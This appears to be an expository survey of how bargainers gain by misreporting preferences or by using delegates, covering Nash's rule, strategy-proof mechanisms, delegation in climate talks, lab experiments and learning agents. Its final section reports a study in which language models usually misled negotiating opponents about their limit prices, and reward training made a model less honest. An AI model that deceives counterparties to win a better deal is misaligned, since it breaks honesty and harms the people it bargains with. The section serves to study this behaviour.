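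Nash's rule can also reward lying when the outcome is common to everyone, even if the disagreement point is fixed. Suppose four residents decide how to divide a town's budget between a playground, a library and a pool, and each cares only about the share that goes to projects they like. Resident 1 likes the playground, resident 2 the playground and the library, resident 3 the library and the pool, and resident 4 the pool. If all are honest, Nash's rule gives half of the budget to the playground and half to the pool. If resident 2 claims to like only the library, the playground gets 25 percent and the other two projects get 37.5 percent each. The share going to projects resident 2 likes rises from 50 to 62.5 percent, while the share going to the project resident 1 likes falls from 50 to 25 percent.

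The town could make this lie useless by barring people from facilities they claim not to like, since resident 2 would then have only the library. But Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) find in *Fair mixing* that some lies still benefit the liar under Nash's rule even with such a ban. Without the ban, a different rule would not solve the problem either. A 2021 theorem by Florian Brandl and colleagues, cited in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026), shows that for budgets like this one, no strategy-proof and efficient rule can guarantee every resident that some money will go to a project they like.

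## How much a lie can gain, and how rules can limit it

No efficient rule for dividing a group's budget can reward honesty and also give every member something, so it makes sense to look for rules that limit the gain from lying. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the members' utilities, does this. Aziz and colleagues proved in 2026 that under this rule no member can more than double their utility by misreporting, and no group of members can coordinate their lies so that each of them more than doubles their utility.

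### Why a lie can at most double the liar's utility

The theorem assumes that each utility function is concave in the division of the budget and never negative, and that some division gives a positive utility. These conditions allow additive values and goods wanted in fixed proportions. Reported utility functions must meet the same conditions, so nobody can claim that an agreement is worse than getting nothing.

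With two parties, a lie can raise the liar's utility by at most 50 percent under Nash's rule. If we rescale the utilities so that the honest agreement is worth 1 to each party, no feasible agreement has utilities that add up to more than 2. If party 1 lies and party 2 is honest, the midpoint guarantee gives party 2 at least half of its best possible gain. That best gain is at least 1, because the honest agreement is worth 1 to party 2. Party 2 therefore gets at least 1/2, which leaves party 1 with at most 3/2.

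With n parties, the utilities can't add up to more than n on this scale, so what the others keep limits what a liar can get. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) shows for goods that when one more party joins, the product of the others' utilities keeps at least ((n − 1)/n)^(n − 1) of its value, which is always more than 1/e (about 37 percent). Aziz and colleagues use the 1/e version for budgets. The exact bound holds whatever the newcomer reports, so the others' average utility stays at or above (n − 1)/n, and the liar gets at most 2 − 1/n.

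*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of lies whose gains come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose there are three goods, which party 1 values at 2, 1 and 0 and party 2 at 0, 1 and 1. If both are honest, party 1 gets the first good and party 2 gets the other two, so each has a utility of 2. If party 1 claims to value the first good at almost nothing and the others at 1 each, it gets the first good and nearly all of the second. Its utility rises to almost 3, and party 2's falls to about 1. In the paper's ten-party version, the liar gains almost 90 percent and each of the other nine loses about 10 percent.

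The bound depends heavily on forbidding parties to claim that an agreement is worse than no deal. If ten risk-neutral parties share one unit of a good and one claims that it would rather have no deal than accept less than 98 percent, Nash's rule gives it a little over 98 percent instead of 10 percent.

The result for groups also does not rule out bribery, because it only guarantees that at least one member of the group fails to double its utility. If eight of the ten parties claim utility functions with an exponent of 0.01, the other two get about 48 percent each. They could then pay the eight for their help.

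A small gain in utility can also be a large gain in goods. A party whose utility is the tenth root of its share can go from 1/11 of the unit to 1/2 by feigning risk neutrality. Its utility rises by only 19 percent, but its opponent's share falls by 45 percent.

Under some other rules for dividing budgets, the possible gain from lying grows with the number of people or projects. One rule gives each resident an equal part of the budget, funds the most popular project with the money of everyone who likes it, and repeats this with the remaining residents. Suppose that among 22 residents, three like the playground and the library, nine like the library and the pool, eight like only the playground, and two like only the pool. The library is funded first, and the pool gets 2/22 of the budget. If one of the two residents who like only the pool claims to like the playground too, the playground ties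 with the library and may be funded first. The pool then gets 10/22, from the nine who like both the library and the pool and the other resident who likes only the pool.

Aziz and colleagues also ran simulations of Nash's rule, and in almost every case at least one person could gain by lying, but never by much. They expect that in practice the effort of learning other people's preferences and working out a good lie may outweigh the gain. They also prove that several large classes of fair or efficient rules can't lower the worst-case limit of 2. For example, maximizing the sum of the square roots of people's utilities does no better.

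For two parties dividing something like a strip of land, Bei and colleagues lower the limit on the gain from lying to one third, using a rule that may be inefficient. Each party marks the point that splits the strip into two parts it values equally. The party whose mark is further left gets everything to the left of its mark, and the other gets everything to the right of its own. They then split the piece between the marks so that each gets at least half of it by its own valuation.

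### Paying for honesty with waste

Cole and colleagues remove the incentive to lie altogether by throwing some of the goods away. Their Partial Allocation mechanism first finds the Nash solution for the reported values. For each party, it then finds the Nash solution that the others would reach if that party were absent. Each party keeps only a fraction of its share:

fraction kept = (product of the others' utilities with the party present) / (product of the others' utilities with the party absent).

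A party that takes a lot from the others therefore keeps a smaller fraction of what it gets. Its final utility is its utility from the Nash solution times this fraction. The numerator times the party's own utility is the Nash product, and the party's report can't affect the denominator. So the party does best when the rule maximizes the Nash product calculated with its true utility. Honest reporting makes the rule do this, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

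In the two-good example, party 1 values good A at 0.8 and good B at 0.2, and party 2 has the opposite values. Party 2 has a utility of 0.8 with party 1 present and would have a utility of 1 without it, because it would get both goods. Party 1 therefore keeps 80 percent of A, for a utility of 0.64, and party 2 likewise keeps 80 percent of B. If party 1 told the lie that works best under Nash's rule, its share would be worth 0.873 to it, but party 2's utility would fall to 0.506. Party 1 would then keep only 50.6 percent of that share, for a utility of about 0.44.

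Honest parties lose a fifth of their goods to prevent a lie that would have gained party 1 only 9 percent. They still do better than if they split each good equally, which would give each a utility of 0.5, but only because their tastes differ enough. If each valued its favorite good at 0.7, the mechanism would give each a utility of 0.49, slightly less than an equal split. With a single good, it would give two parties a quarter each and discard the other half.

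Two parties with equal weight always keep at least half of the utility the Nash solution would give them, and members of any larger group keep more than 1/e of theirs. Cole and colleagues prove that no rule under which honesty is always the best strategy can guarantee two parties more than three quarters of their Nash utility, or members of large groups much more than half.

The argument for two parties goes roughly as follows. Suppose there are 202 items, and each party values one favorite at 201 and every other item at 1. The favorites differ, so Nash's rule gives each party its favorite and half of the rest, worth 301. If party 1 claims to value every item at 1, Nash's rule gives it everything except party 2's favorite. A rule that guarantees each party 80 percent of what Nash's rule gives it must then give party 1 about 80 percent of those 201 items, and Cole and colleagues let its true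 favorite be an item of which it gets at least that share. By its true values, party 1 then gets about 320 by lying. To make lying unprofitable, the rule would have to give each party at least 320 when both are honest, which is impossible because the items are worth at most 602 to the two of them together.

The fractions work because keeping 80 percent of a bundle gives 80 percent of its utility, which isn't true for a risk-averse party. A lottery avoids this problem by letting each party keep its whole share with a probability equal to the fraction, and otherwise giving it nothing. When a party with square-root utility and a risk-neutral party divide one unit, the first gets a third of the unit with probability 2/3, for an expected utility of 0.385. If it feigned risk neutrality, it would get half of the unit with probability 1/2, for an expected utility of 0.354. However, an equal split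 would give both parties more expected utility than this lottery, and would also leave them no reason to lie.

As a compromise, Bei and colleagues raise the fraction to a power c between 0 and 1. When the parties are dividing goods, lying can then multiply a party's utility by at most 2^(1 − c), and each party keeps at least e^(−c) of its Nash utility. With c = 1/2, nobody can gain more than about 41 percent by lying, and everyone keeps at least about 61 percent of their Nash utility. In the two-good example, c = 1/4 is enough to remove any gain from lying, and each party keeps about 95 percent of its favorite good, for a utility of 0.757.

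Waste can also be small when many people want each good. Cole and colleagues have another mechanism for this case. If everyone has the same budget and every good has a market price of at least nine times that budget, the mechanism guarantees each person at least 90 percent of their Nash utility. They suggest that it would have suited Czechoslovakia's sale of state-owned firms in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

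Both mechanisms need someone who will actually discard the goods. In the two-good example, each party would like to retrieve the discarded fifth of its good after the talks. If they expect to get it back, the outcome is the ordinary Nash solution, and party 1 again gains by lying.

### A game that finds the Nash solution

Sometimes the parties know each other's utility functions but an arbitrator doesn't. Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, explains that the arbitrator can then have the parties play a game whose equilibrium outcome is the agreement the arbitrator would have chosen with full information. J. V. Howard designed such a game for the Nash solution in 1992. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe a simpler version by Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson. It has four stages:

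1. Party 1 proposes an agreement.
2. Party 2 proposes another agreement and names a probability p.
3. The talks break down with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, the game continues.
4. Party 1 chooses between party 2's proposal and a gamble that gives party 1's own proposal with probability p and disagreement otherwise.

Suppose again that party 1 has square-root utility, party 2 is risk neutral, and they are dividing one unit. The Nash solution gives party 1 a third. If party 1 asks for half, party 2's best response is to offer a third and name a p of about 0.82. Party 1 will accept the offer if the game continues, because it values a sure third as much as an 82 percent chance of half. Party 2 gets two thirds with probability 0.82, which is better for it than a sure half. Party 1 gets a third with probability 0.82. It would have done better to ask for a third at the start, because party 2 then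 couldn't gain by naming a p below 1, and party 1 would get the third for certain.

Party 2 can name a low p to punish a greedy proposal, but this also raises its own risk of getting nothing. This trade-off leads to the Nash solution. *The Nash Solution*, a textbook chapter by Martin Osborne and Rubinstein, points out that the game is short, which would suit a planner, but looks less like real bargaining than a game in which the parties take turns making offers.

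The stages matter because no game in which the parties choose simultaneously can always produce the Nash solution as its only equilibrium outcome. *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules* (Haake and Trockel, 2007) gives Howard's example. One deal is worth 1 to each party. Another is worth 2 to party 2 and either 0 or 3/4 to party 1. Nash's rule picks the first deal if the second is worth 0 to party 1, and the second deal if it is worth 3/4. But party 1 likes the first deal best in both cases, and party 2's utilities don't change, so any equilibrium that leads to the first deal in one case is still an equilibrium in the other. Haake and Trockel avoid the problem by having the parties choose among complete bargaining rules instead of single deals.

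Miyagawa extends the approach to a family of bargaining rules, including Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Anbarci and Sun change the game to give one party more bargaining power. In all these games, the parties name numbers and agreements and never describe their preferences.

However, the games protect only against lies to the arbitrator. If party 1 has convinced party 2 that it is risk neutral, it can ask for half of the unit in Howard's game. Party 2 will agree, because it will believe that party 1 would accept a third only if p were 2/3 or less.

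### Agreements that leave no reason to lie

When neither side knows the other's utility function, lies can prevent deals that would benefit both. Suppose a buyer and a seller negotiate over an object. Each party's value for it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only that party knows it. If both are risk neutral and honest, Nash's rule sets the price halfway between the two values. But the buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating it. In one equilibrium, the buyer reports two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and the seller reports two thirds of its value plus $25. If the true values are $60 and $40, the reports are $48.33 and $51.67, so there is no sale, although a sale would have gained them $20 in total.

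A mediator could get the same results by asking the parties for their true values, applying these distortions itself and then using Nash's rule. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because the mediator already adjusts each report in the way that suits that party best. The same method works for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure. So to find out what bargainers with private information can achieve, it is enough to study plans that give nobody a reason to lie.

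In *Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite show how to find the plan with the largest expected gains from trade among those that give both parties reason to be honest and to take part. In this example, that is the plan just described. It leads to a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's, and it captures 84 percent of the possible gains.

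A theory of bargaining must also say which honest plan the parties should choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's theory to private information in 1972, in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. Their formula treats each utility function a party might have as a separate bargainer, raises that bargainer's gain to the power of the function's probability, and multiplies the results. In 1979, Myerson applied this product to the set of honest plans.

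For example, suppose party 2 is risk neutral, and party 1 is equally likely to be risk neutral or to have square-root utility. If the plan used only sure shares of the unit, party 1 would always claim to be whichever type got more. Gambles can separate the types. The honest plan with the largest product gives party 1 a sure 30 percent if it says it is risk averse, and a 55 percent chance of the whole unit if it says it is risk neutral. A risk-averse party 1 values the two equally, so it gains nothing by claiming to be risk neutral. The gamble wastes nothing here because party 2 is risk neutral, but it would be wasteful if party 2 were risk averse too.

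*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) derives a different generalization of the Nash solution from three conditions. One is, roughly, that if random dictatorship, a coin toss for the right to dictate the terms, would be efficient among honest plans, it must count as a solution. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies parties whose private information comes out by the time they carry out the agreement, so the contract can depend on it. It finds that the efficient outcomes of a simple two-stage game belong to Myerson's solution as the obstacles to bargaining shrink.

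When there are several goods, getting people to report their desires honestly usually requires dividing the goods inefficiently. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) gives an example in which A and B share two goods. A either wants both goods strongly and equally, or wants them weakly and cares more about the first. B wants both equally. A plan that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities would give A more when its desires are strong, so A would always claim that they are. The best plan that keeps A honest gives it more than the first plan does when it reports weak desires. When A reports strong desires, the plan gives it too little of the first good compared with the second, because a liar would want the first good most. A and B would then both benefit from a trade.

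But if they expect to make that trade, A has a reason to lie again. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that the parties need a binding commitment not to renegotiate. Such a commitment is hard to keep because both parties would gain by breaking it once the reports are in. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that gambles may also help if A is much more risk averse when its desires are weak than when they are strong. Attaching a gamble to the report of strong desires would then discourage A from making that report falsely.

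### Inspection, secrecy, competition and reputation

Negotiators without a mediator can try simpler protections, such as checking what the other side says about its preferences, for example by offering it gambles or a swap of the two shares. If party 2 could see party 1's utility function, party 1 would gain nothing by lying about it. But if party 1 had really changed its values, or sent a delegate with different ones, it would pass the check unless party 2 could also learn its original values.

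A party that hides its preferences makes some of the other party's lies riskier, because the liar may end up with the wrong good, but a little secrecy doesn't help much. In the two-good example, suppose party 1 knows only that party 2 values A at between 0.1 and 0.3. Party 1 can safely claim to value A at just over 0.3 and get a utility of 0.857, compared with 0.873 if it knew party 2's value exactly. This cautious lie gains nothing only if party 2 might value A at 0.5 or more. When a single good is divided, secrecy doesn't protect against a party that feigns risk neutrality. Secrecy also rules out Howard's game, which requires the parties to know each other's utilities.

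Competition can be a stronger defense. Suppose two parties with party 1's values and two with party 2's share two units of each good under Nash's rule. If one of the first pair exaggerates how much it wants B, competition for A falls, but the other member of the pair gets more of A, and the liar ends up worse off than if it had been honest. The lie that worked against a single opponent would lower its utility from 0.8 to 0.13. The number of parties matters less than whether anyone else wants the same things as the liar. In Bei and colleagues' ten-party example, the liar gains so much because nobody else wants its favorite good.

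Even in a two-party negotiation, a party can benefit from having other possible partners. If party 2 could get a utility of 0.7 from somebody else, it wouldn't accept the 0.506 it would get under party 1's best lie. Party 1 could then get a utility of at most 0.825.

Reputation can deter lies between parties who expect to deal with each other again. Suppose party 2 will insist on an equal split of both goods from then on if it catches party 1 lying. Party 1 gains 0.073 from the lie but, if caught, loses 0.3 in every later deal. If the parties expect ten more deals, a 3 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make the lie unprofitable on average. But lies about preferences are hard to detect, and the people in Gratch and colleagues' experiment trusted the liar about as much as the honest negotiator.

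A party can also build a false reputation for risk neutrality. If someone with square-root utility publicly turns down a sure half of a unit for a coin toss over the whole, they lose about 0.21 in expected utility. If this convinces future opponents that they are risk neutral, they gain about 0.13 in each later deal with a risk-neutral opponent, so two deals more than make up for the loss.

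## Sending a representative with different preferences

A risk-averse bargainer can also hire a risk-neutral delegate instead of pretending to be risk neutral. Suppose a principal with square-root utility sends a risk-neutral delegate to divide one unit with a risk-neutral opponent. The delegate earns a commission of 10 percent of whatever the principal's side gets, and nothing if the talks fail. The commission only rescales the delegate's utility, which doesn't affect Nash's solution, so the principal's side gets half. After paying the delegate, the principal has 45 percent of the unit, compared with a third from bargaining in person. The principal gains from hiring the delegate as long as the commission is less than a third.

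Delegation doesn't require anyone to lie, but the opponent can respond by hiring a delegate too. Two risk-neutral delegates split the unit equally, as do two parties who feign risk neutrality.

A principal can also shape a delegate's preferences through pay. Suppose the parties can agree only on sure divisions, and the delegate gets $1,000 for any deal that secures at least 70 percent for the principal and nothing otherwise. All qualifying deals are worth the same to the delegate, so the Nash product is largest at the one that gives the opponent the most, a 70/30 split. By reporting a false concave utility function, the principal could get at most half against a risk-neutral opponent.

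### Delegates as commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling described the tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He argued that a bargainer can gain by being visibly unable to give way, and that a delegate can provide this inability by having instructions that are hard to change or interests of their own. His example of the second is car insurance. A driver's threat to sue over an accident isn't very convincing, but an insurance company's threat is credible because the company has to protect its reputation in later cases.

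Stephen Jones's 1989 article *Have Your Lawyer Call My Lawyer* applied Nash's rule to delegates. In his model, two principals each choose somebody to negotiate the division of two private goods. Segendorff's *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (1998) reports Jones's main finding that delegation can never make both principals better off than bargaining in person, because the Nash solution for the principals' own utilities is already Pareto efficient. Delegation can therefore help one principal only at the other's expense, or hurt both.

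In work on delegated bargaining from 1992 and 1993, Dallas Burtraw allowed a broader class of utility functions than Crawford and Varian had and found several equilibria instead of one. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that if both principals can sign a wide enough range of pay contracts with their delegates, and everyone can see the contracts, then any cooperative outcome can be the only equilibrium in which nobody relies on an empty threat. This makes it hard to predict which division the parties will reach.

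### Two nations and a public good

In these models, the payoffs from failing to agree do not depend on who negotiates. Segendorff lets the choice of delegate affect what happens if the talks fail, and finds that delegation can then leave both principals worse off than if they had never negotiated.

His model has two nations with one unit of resources each. A nation can spend its unit on a private good, such as health care, or on a public good that benefits both nations, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Let x1 and x2 be the fractions that the nations spend on the public good. A citizen of nation 1 has utility

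x1 + x2 + θ ln(1 − x1),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the citizen cares about the private good. A citizen of nation 2 has x2 in the last term instead. Citizens of the same nation have different values of θ.

If nation 1 decides alone, another unit of spending on the public good gives its citizen a benefit of 1 and a loss of θ/(1 − x1), so the citizen's ideal is x1 = 1 − θ, whatever nation 2 does. But the spending also helps nation 2. If both nations' decision-makers have the same θ and count the benefit to both sides, each nation should spend 1 − θ/2. With θ = 0.2, each nation spends 80 percent when deciding alone and 90 percent under an efficient agreement.

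One citizen in each nation is the principal, whom Segendorff compares to a decisive voter. The principal may appoint any citizen, including herself, as delegate. The delegate gets a fixed wage, so he cares about the policy in the same way as any other citizen with the same θ. The two delegates then reach the Nash solution for their own utility functions.

Everything depends on who decides if the talks fail. With low authority, the delegates report back and each principal chooses her own nation's spending. With high authority, each delegate makes that choice himself. Segendorff suggests thinking of a president whose decisions the public could reverse only by causing a political crisis. His example with θ = 0.2 for both principals comes out as follows:

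| Arrangement | Delegates' θ | Spending on the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | none | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals bargain in person | 0.2 | 90% | 1.340 |
| Delegates with low authority | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Delegates with high authority | 0.5 | 75% | 1.223 |

To see why the principals choose delegates unlike themselves, suppose that only nation 1 sends a delegate with θ = 0.5, and that he has high authority. If the talks fail, he will spend just 50 percent on the public good, so nation 2 has more to lose from a breakdown. He also really regards spending on the public good as expensive. Under the Nash solution, nation 1 spends 69 percent and nation 2 spends 92 percent. Principal 1's utility is 1.380, better than from bargaining in person, while principal 2's is 1.099, worse than without talks. Principal 2 can raise hers to 1.223 by also sending a delegate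 with θ = 0.5, but then both principals are worse off than without talks, an outcome Segendorff compares to the prisoners' dilemma.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. When the principals bargain in person, each nation spends more on the public good than its principal would choose unilaterally. By sending a slightly tougher delegate, a principal lowers her own nation's spending and raises the other's, and she benefits from both changes. She gains from a tougher delegate until her nation's spending is so far below her ideal that further cuts hurt her as much as the other nation's extra spending helps. So in any equilibrium where both principals reach this point, both nations spend less than they would have without talks, and both principals are worse off. If θ = 0.45 for both principals, neither reaches it. Each picks the most extreme delegate available, with θ = 1, and both nations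 spend 50 percent instead of 55.

With low authority, a delegate can't affect what happens if the talks fail, but a tougher one still gets an agreement that asks less of his nation. If only nation 1 sends a delegate with θ = 0.28, principal 1's utility rises from 1.340 to 1.355 and principal 2's falls to 1.316. When both nations do this, both principals lose a little compared with bargaining in person. But they remain better off than without talks, because a principal can always negotiate in person and get a deal she prefers to a breakdown. Segendorff proves that in every equilibrium with low authority, both principals are better off than without talks, and at least one is worse off than if both had bargained in person.

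The four arrangements rank in the same order when the principals differ. If θ is 0.3 for principal 1 and 0.2 for principal 2, they send delegates with θ of 0.69 and 0.58 under high authority. The principals' utilities are then 1.057 and 1.106, compared with 1.139 and 1.178 without talks.

These delegates have more concave utility functions than their principals, whereas a principal dividing a single good wants a delegate with a less concave one. Segendorff notes that concavity still weakens a delegate here, but that the other side's worse fallback and the delegate's stronger taste for the private good outweigh it. A principal therefore can't rely on a bolder representative to get a better deal, because what the delegate wants matters more here than boldness.

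When Segendorff lets each nation choose how much authority to grant its delegate, both grant full authority in equilibrium, even though keeping the final decision at home would do less harm. Both also send delegates with relatively little interest in the public good.

### Climate negotiators who care less about the climate

Economists have since applied this argument to climate talks, where the principal may be a government or the median voter. In a 2005 model by Wolfgang Buchholz, Alexander Haupt and Wolfgang Peters, voters in two countries elect the governments that will negotiate. If pollution harms both countries equally wherever it comes from, voters elect governments that put no value on the environment, and the talks achieve nothing.

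In *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, Arvaniti and Habla (2020) trace this extreme result to the assumption that each further cut in emissions costs a country the same as the last. They assume instead that each cut costs more than the last. Their delegates have high authority and negotiate the number of tradable emission permits. The principals again choose delegates who care less about climate damage than they do, but total emissions are still lower than they would be without cooperation.

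However, one of the principals may still be worse off than without a deal. Arvaniti and Habla find that both benefit if their costs from an extra ton of emissions differ by a factor of at least three, or if the countries are nearly alike. Both also benefit if a country that suffers a lot from emissions but can cut them cheaply bargains with one that suffers little but finds cuts expensive, though they consider this case unlikely in practice.

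Permit trading makes the problem worse because it involves payments between the countries. Each principal wants the payment to favor her own country, so she sends a delegate who cares even less about the climate. For realistic costs and benefits, Arvaniti and Habla conclude that emissions caps without permit trading are more likely to help both sides, even though trading would make the cuts cheaper if nobody behaved strategically.

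### Mandates that nobody can see

A delegate's contract can influence the opponent only if the opponent knows about it. Suppose a principal secretly promises the $1,000 bonus for securing at least 70 percent. The opponent's offer can't depend on a contract it can't see. If the opponent offers 50 percent, the principal would do better with a contract under which the delegate accepts. The opponent can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the delegate will reject that offer.

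Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that unobservable contracts can't act as commitments if everybody knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between a principal and a delegate, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Observable contracts can also fail if the principal can change them. The opponent could offer 45 percent and suggest that the principal pay the delegate the bonus for accepting it. All three would prefer this to a breakdown, so the opponent needn't take the 70 percent line seriously.

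Katz also replies to the objection, arguing that his conditions typically don't hold and that a contract may then commit the delegate through terms the principal wrote for other reasons. For example, a firm may pay a salesperson a steep commission to make them work hard, which also gives the salesperson a real reason to hold out for a high price. The opponent doesn't need to see the contract if it can guess that a sensible firm would write one like this.

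A delegate's personal convictions are also easier to observe than a contract and harder to change. *Strategic Delegation and Centralised Climate Policy* states that a principal has an incentive to choose a delegate with different preferences only because the other side can observe those preferences. The 2017 paper defends this assumption when the delegates are high-level politicians, who generally have well-known agendas. The defense is less convincing for a lawyer or an estate agent whom the other side has never met.

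Some contracts may also be visible and hard to change, so they can serve as commitments. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (2001) considers a seller who hires an intermediary to deal with a buyer, where everyone is risk neutral. If the contract has no commitment value, a simple linear contract is best. If it does have commitment value, the seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying the intermediary a commission on anything above it.

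### Delegates who are deliberately hard to read

Uncertainty about a delegate's preferences can help the principal if the other side knows how likely each possible preference is. Suppose a seller owns something worth $50 to her and $100 to a buyer, and the buyer can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller negotiates in person, the buyer offers $50 and keeps the whole gain from the trade.

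Now suppose the seller sends a delegate whose lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $35 or $65. On average, the delegate is no tougher than the seller. The buyer can offer $65, which both types accept, and gain $35. Offering $35, which only one type accepts, gives an expected gain of half of $65, or $32.50. The buyer therefore offers $65, and the seller gains $15.

The seller does best by choosing a delegate whose price is about $16.67 above or below her own. If the delegate's two possible prices were $30 and $70, the buyer would offer $30. Half the time there would be no deal, and otherwise the delegate would sell the object for $20 less than it was worth to the seller.

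Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum introduced this idea in 2020 for bargaining over a fixed sum. Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, extend it to a public good. One player proposes how much of the good each will provide and a payment between them, and the other player's delegate accepts or refuses. The delegate has private political costs or benefits from each unit of the good that average zero. A politician might fear losing an election over the deal or take pride in it. Lamprecht and Thum suggest appointing a delegate without a track record, or giving the decision to a group whose procedure is hard to predict.

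In their equilibrium, the principal with the unreadable delegate gains, and the parties always reach an agreement, even if both use such delegates. But they provide too little of the public good. To be sure the delegate accepts, the proposer has to compensate the delegate as if every unit had a political cost, and so asks for fewer units. In Konrad and Thum's model, the size of the gain is fixed, so this loss can't occur, but the talks may fail when both sides use unreadable delegates.

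### Human delegates in experiments

The theory assumes that delegates pursue their own preferences and that the other side responds rationally to them. Laboratory experiments support the first assumption better than the second.

Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) observe in *Bargaining through agents* that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always reach efficient agreements, while negotiations outside it often break down. They suggest that this is because representatives usually conduct real negotiations. When they had representatives bargain in the laboratory, inefficiency rose substantially.

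Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use a delegate or chose to. Schelling's argument doesn't explain this, because a proposer who makes the only offer doesn't need a commitment. People may be less angry at an unfair offer from an intermediary. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept unfair offers more readily when an uninterested party or a random device makes them.

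In this experiment, responders who used a delegate whom the proposer couldn't observe got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a harsh offer. This result goes further than Katz's argument, which implies only that a hidden delegate shouldn't strengthen the responder.

Haruvy and Roth (2022), in *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, measured how closely a human delegate follows a mandate. A proposer named an offer between 0 and 10, and a delegate then decided what to offer the responder. The experiment had eight versions with 40 participants each. The proposal could be binding, a suggestion, an upper limit or a lower limit, and the delegate's screen showed either all offers or only the permitted ones.

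When the proposal was only a suggestion and the screen showed every offer, a delegate whose proposer wanted to offer nothing still offered about 2.7 on average, and each extra unit in the proposal raised the delegate's offer by only 0.43. In the versions where the screen showed only permitted offers, what participants had said they would offer as proposers predicted their choices as delegates better than their proposers' requests did. Most proposers therefore couldn't get a delegate to bargain hard just by asking, and would have had to choose a tough person or give binding instructions.

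Principals don't always choose the delegate that theory recommends. In a standard model of two competing firms, each owner does better by paying the manager a bonus for sales as well as profits, because an aggressive manager makes the rival produce less. If both owners do this, both firms earn less than if neither did. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) reports that participants acting as owners rarely chose the sales bonus. Their choice was rational because managers with different contracts didn't behave as the theory predicted, so the bonus wouldn't have raised owners' profits.

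### Software delegates that learn

Software can follow instructions more closely than a person can, but its user may then have a reason to give it false ones. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers users who each tell a program what they want, as advertisers do when they let software bid for them. The programs then play the same game against each other many times. Each uses a learning method that minimizes regret, so in the long run it does about as well as if it had always played the best single action.

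A user may do better by giving such a program the wrong goals. A program with the user's real goals will do its best to achieve them, but the other programs adapt to what it does, and they may act in ways that help the user more if it pursues different goals.

One of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples is a market with two firms, where the price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce and each unit costs 1/2 to make.

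- If both firms report this cost to their programs, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36, or about 0.028.
- If firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8, its program produces more and firm 2's program learns to produce less. Firm 1 earns 1/32, or about 0.031, and firm 2 earns about 0.016.
- In the equilibrium between the users, both report 2/5. Each firm produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, or 0.020.

The false cost has the same effect as a manager's sales bonus, and the result is again like a prisoners' dilemma. But the rival doesn't need to see the report, because its program learns from the quantities produced. Repeated play can therefore replace the visible contract that a one-time negotiation would require.

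Players sometimes do at least as well when both mislead their programs as when both are honest. In some two-player games, one player has a dominant strategy but would do better if it could commit to another action before the other player moved. It can achieve this by misstating its goals to its program. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the player with the dominant strategy gets 2 if both are honest. If both manipulate their programs, they can get close to 3 and 4, which is better for both than honesty. In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, each can gain by misleading its own program while the other is honest, but in equilibrium both get exactly what they would get if both were honest.

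Even under a strategy-proof rule, people who act through a representative can gain by misrepresenting their preferences to it. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan report in a companion paper that users of some common learning programs still gain by misstating their values to the programs. When the winner pays their own bid, which normally encourages people to bid below their value, users prefer to tell their programs the truth.

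### Language models that bargain

Language models can negotiate in words, so they can also lie to the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models haggled over goods such as a kilogram of rice or a can of tuna. Each side's limit price was the price it could get on the open market, and the buyer's was always higher than the seller's. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

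Both sides valued money linearly, so the useful lie was about the limit price, as it was for the buyer and seller with private values in the previous section.

Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba split the gains roughly equally when both sides knew both limits. When only one side knew both, another language model rated that side's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 2 means withholding information without lying. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, so the informed side usually misled its opponent. The uninformed side still got 58 to 70 percent of the gains, because it opened with more ambitious prices and the informed side gave way.

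Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the gains. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45 percent of the distance between the two limits when the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller raised prices by 35 or 47 percent of that distance, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

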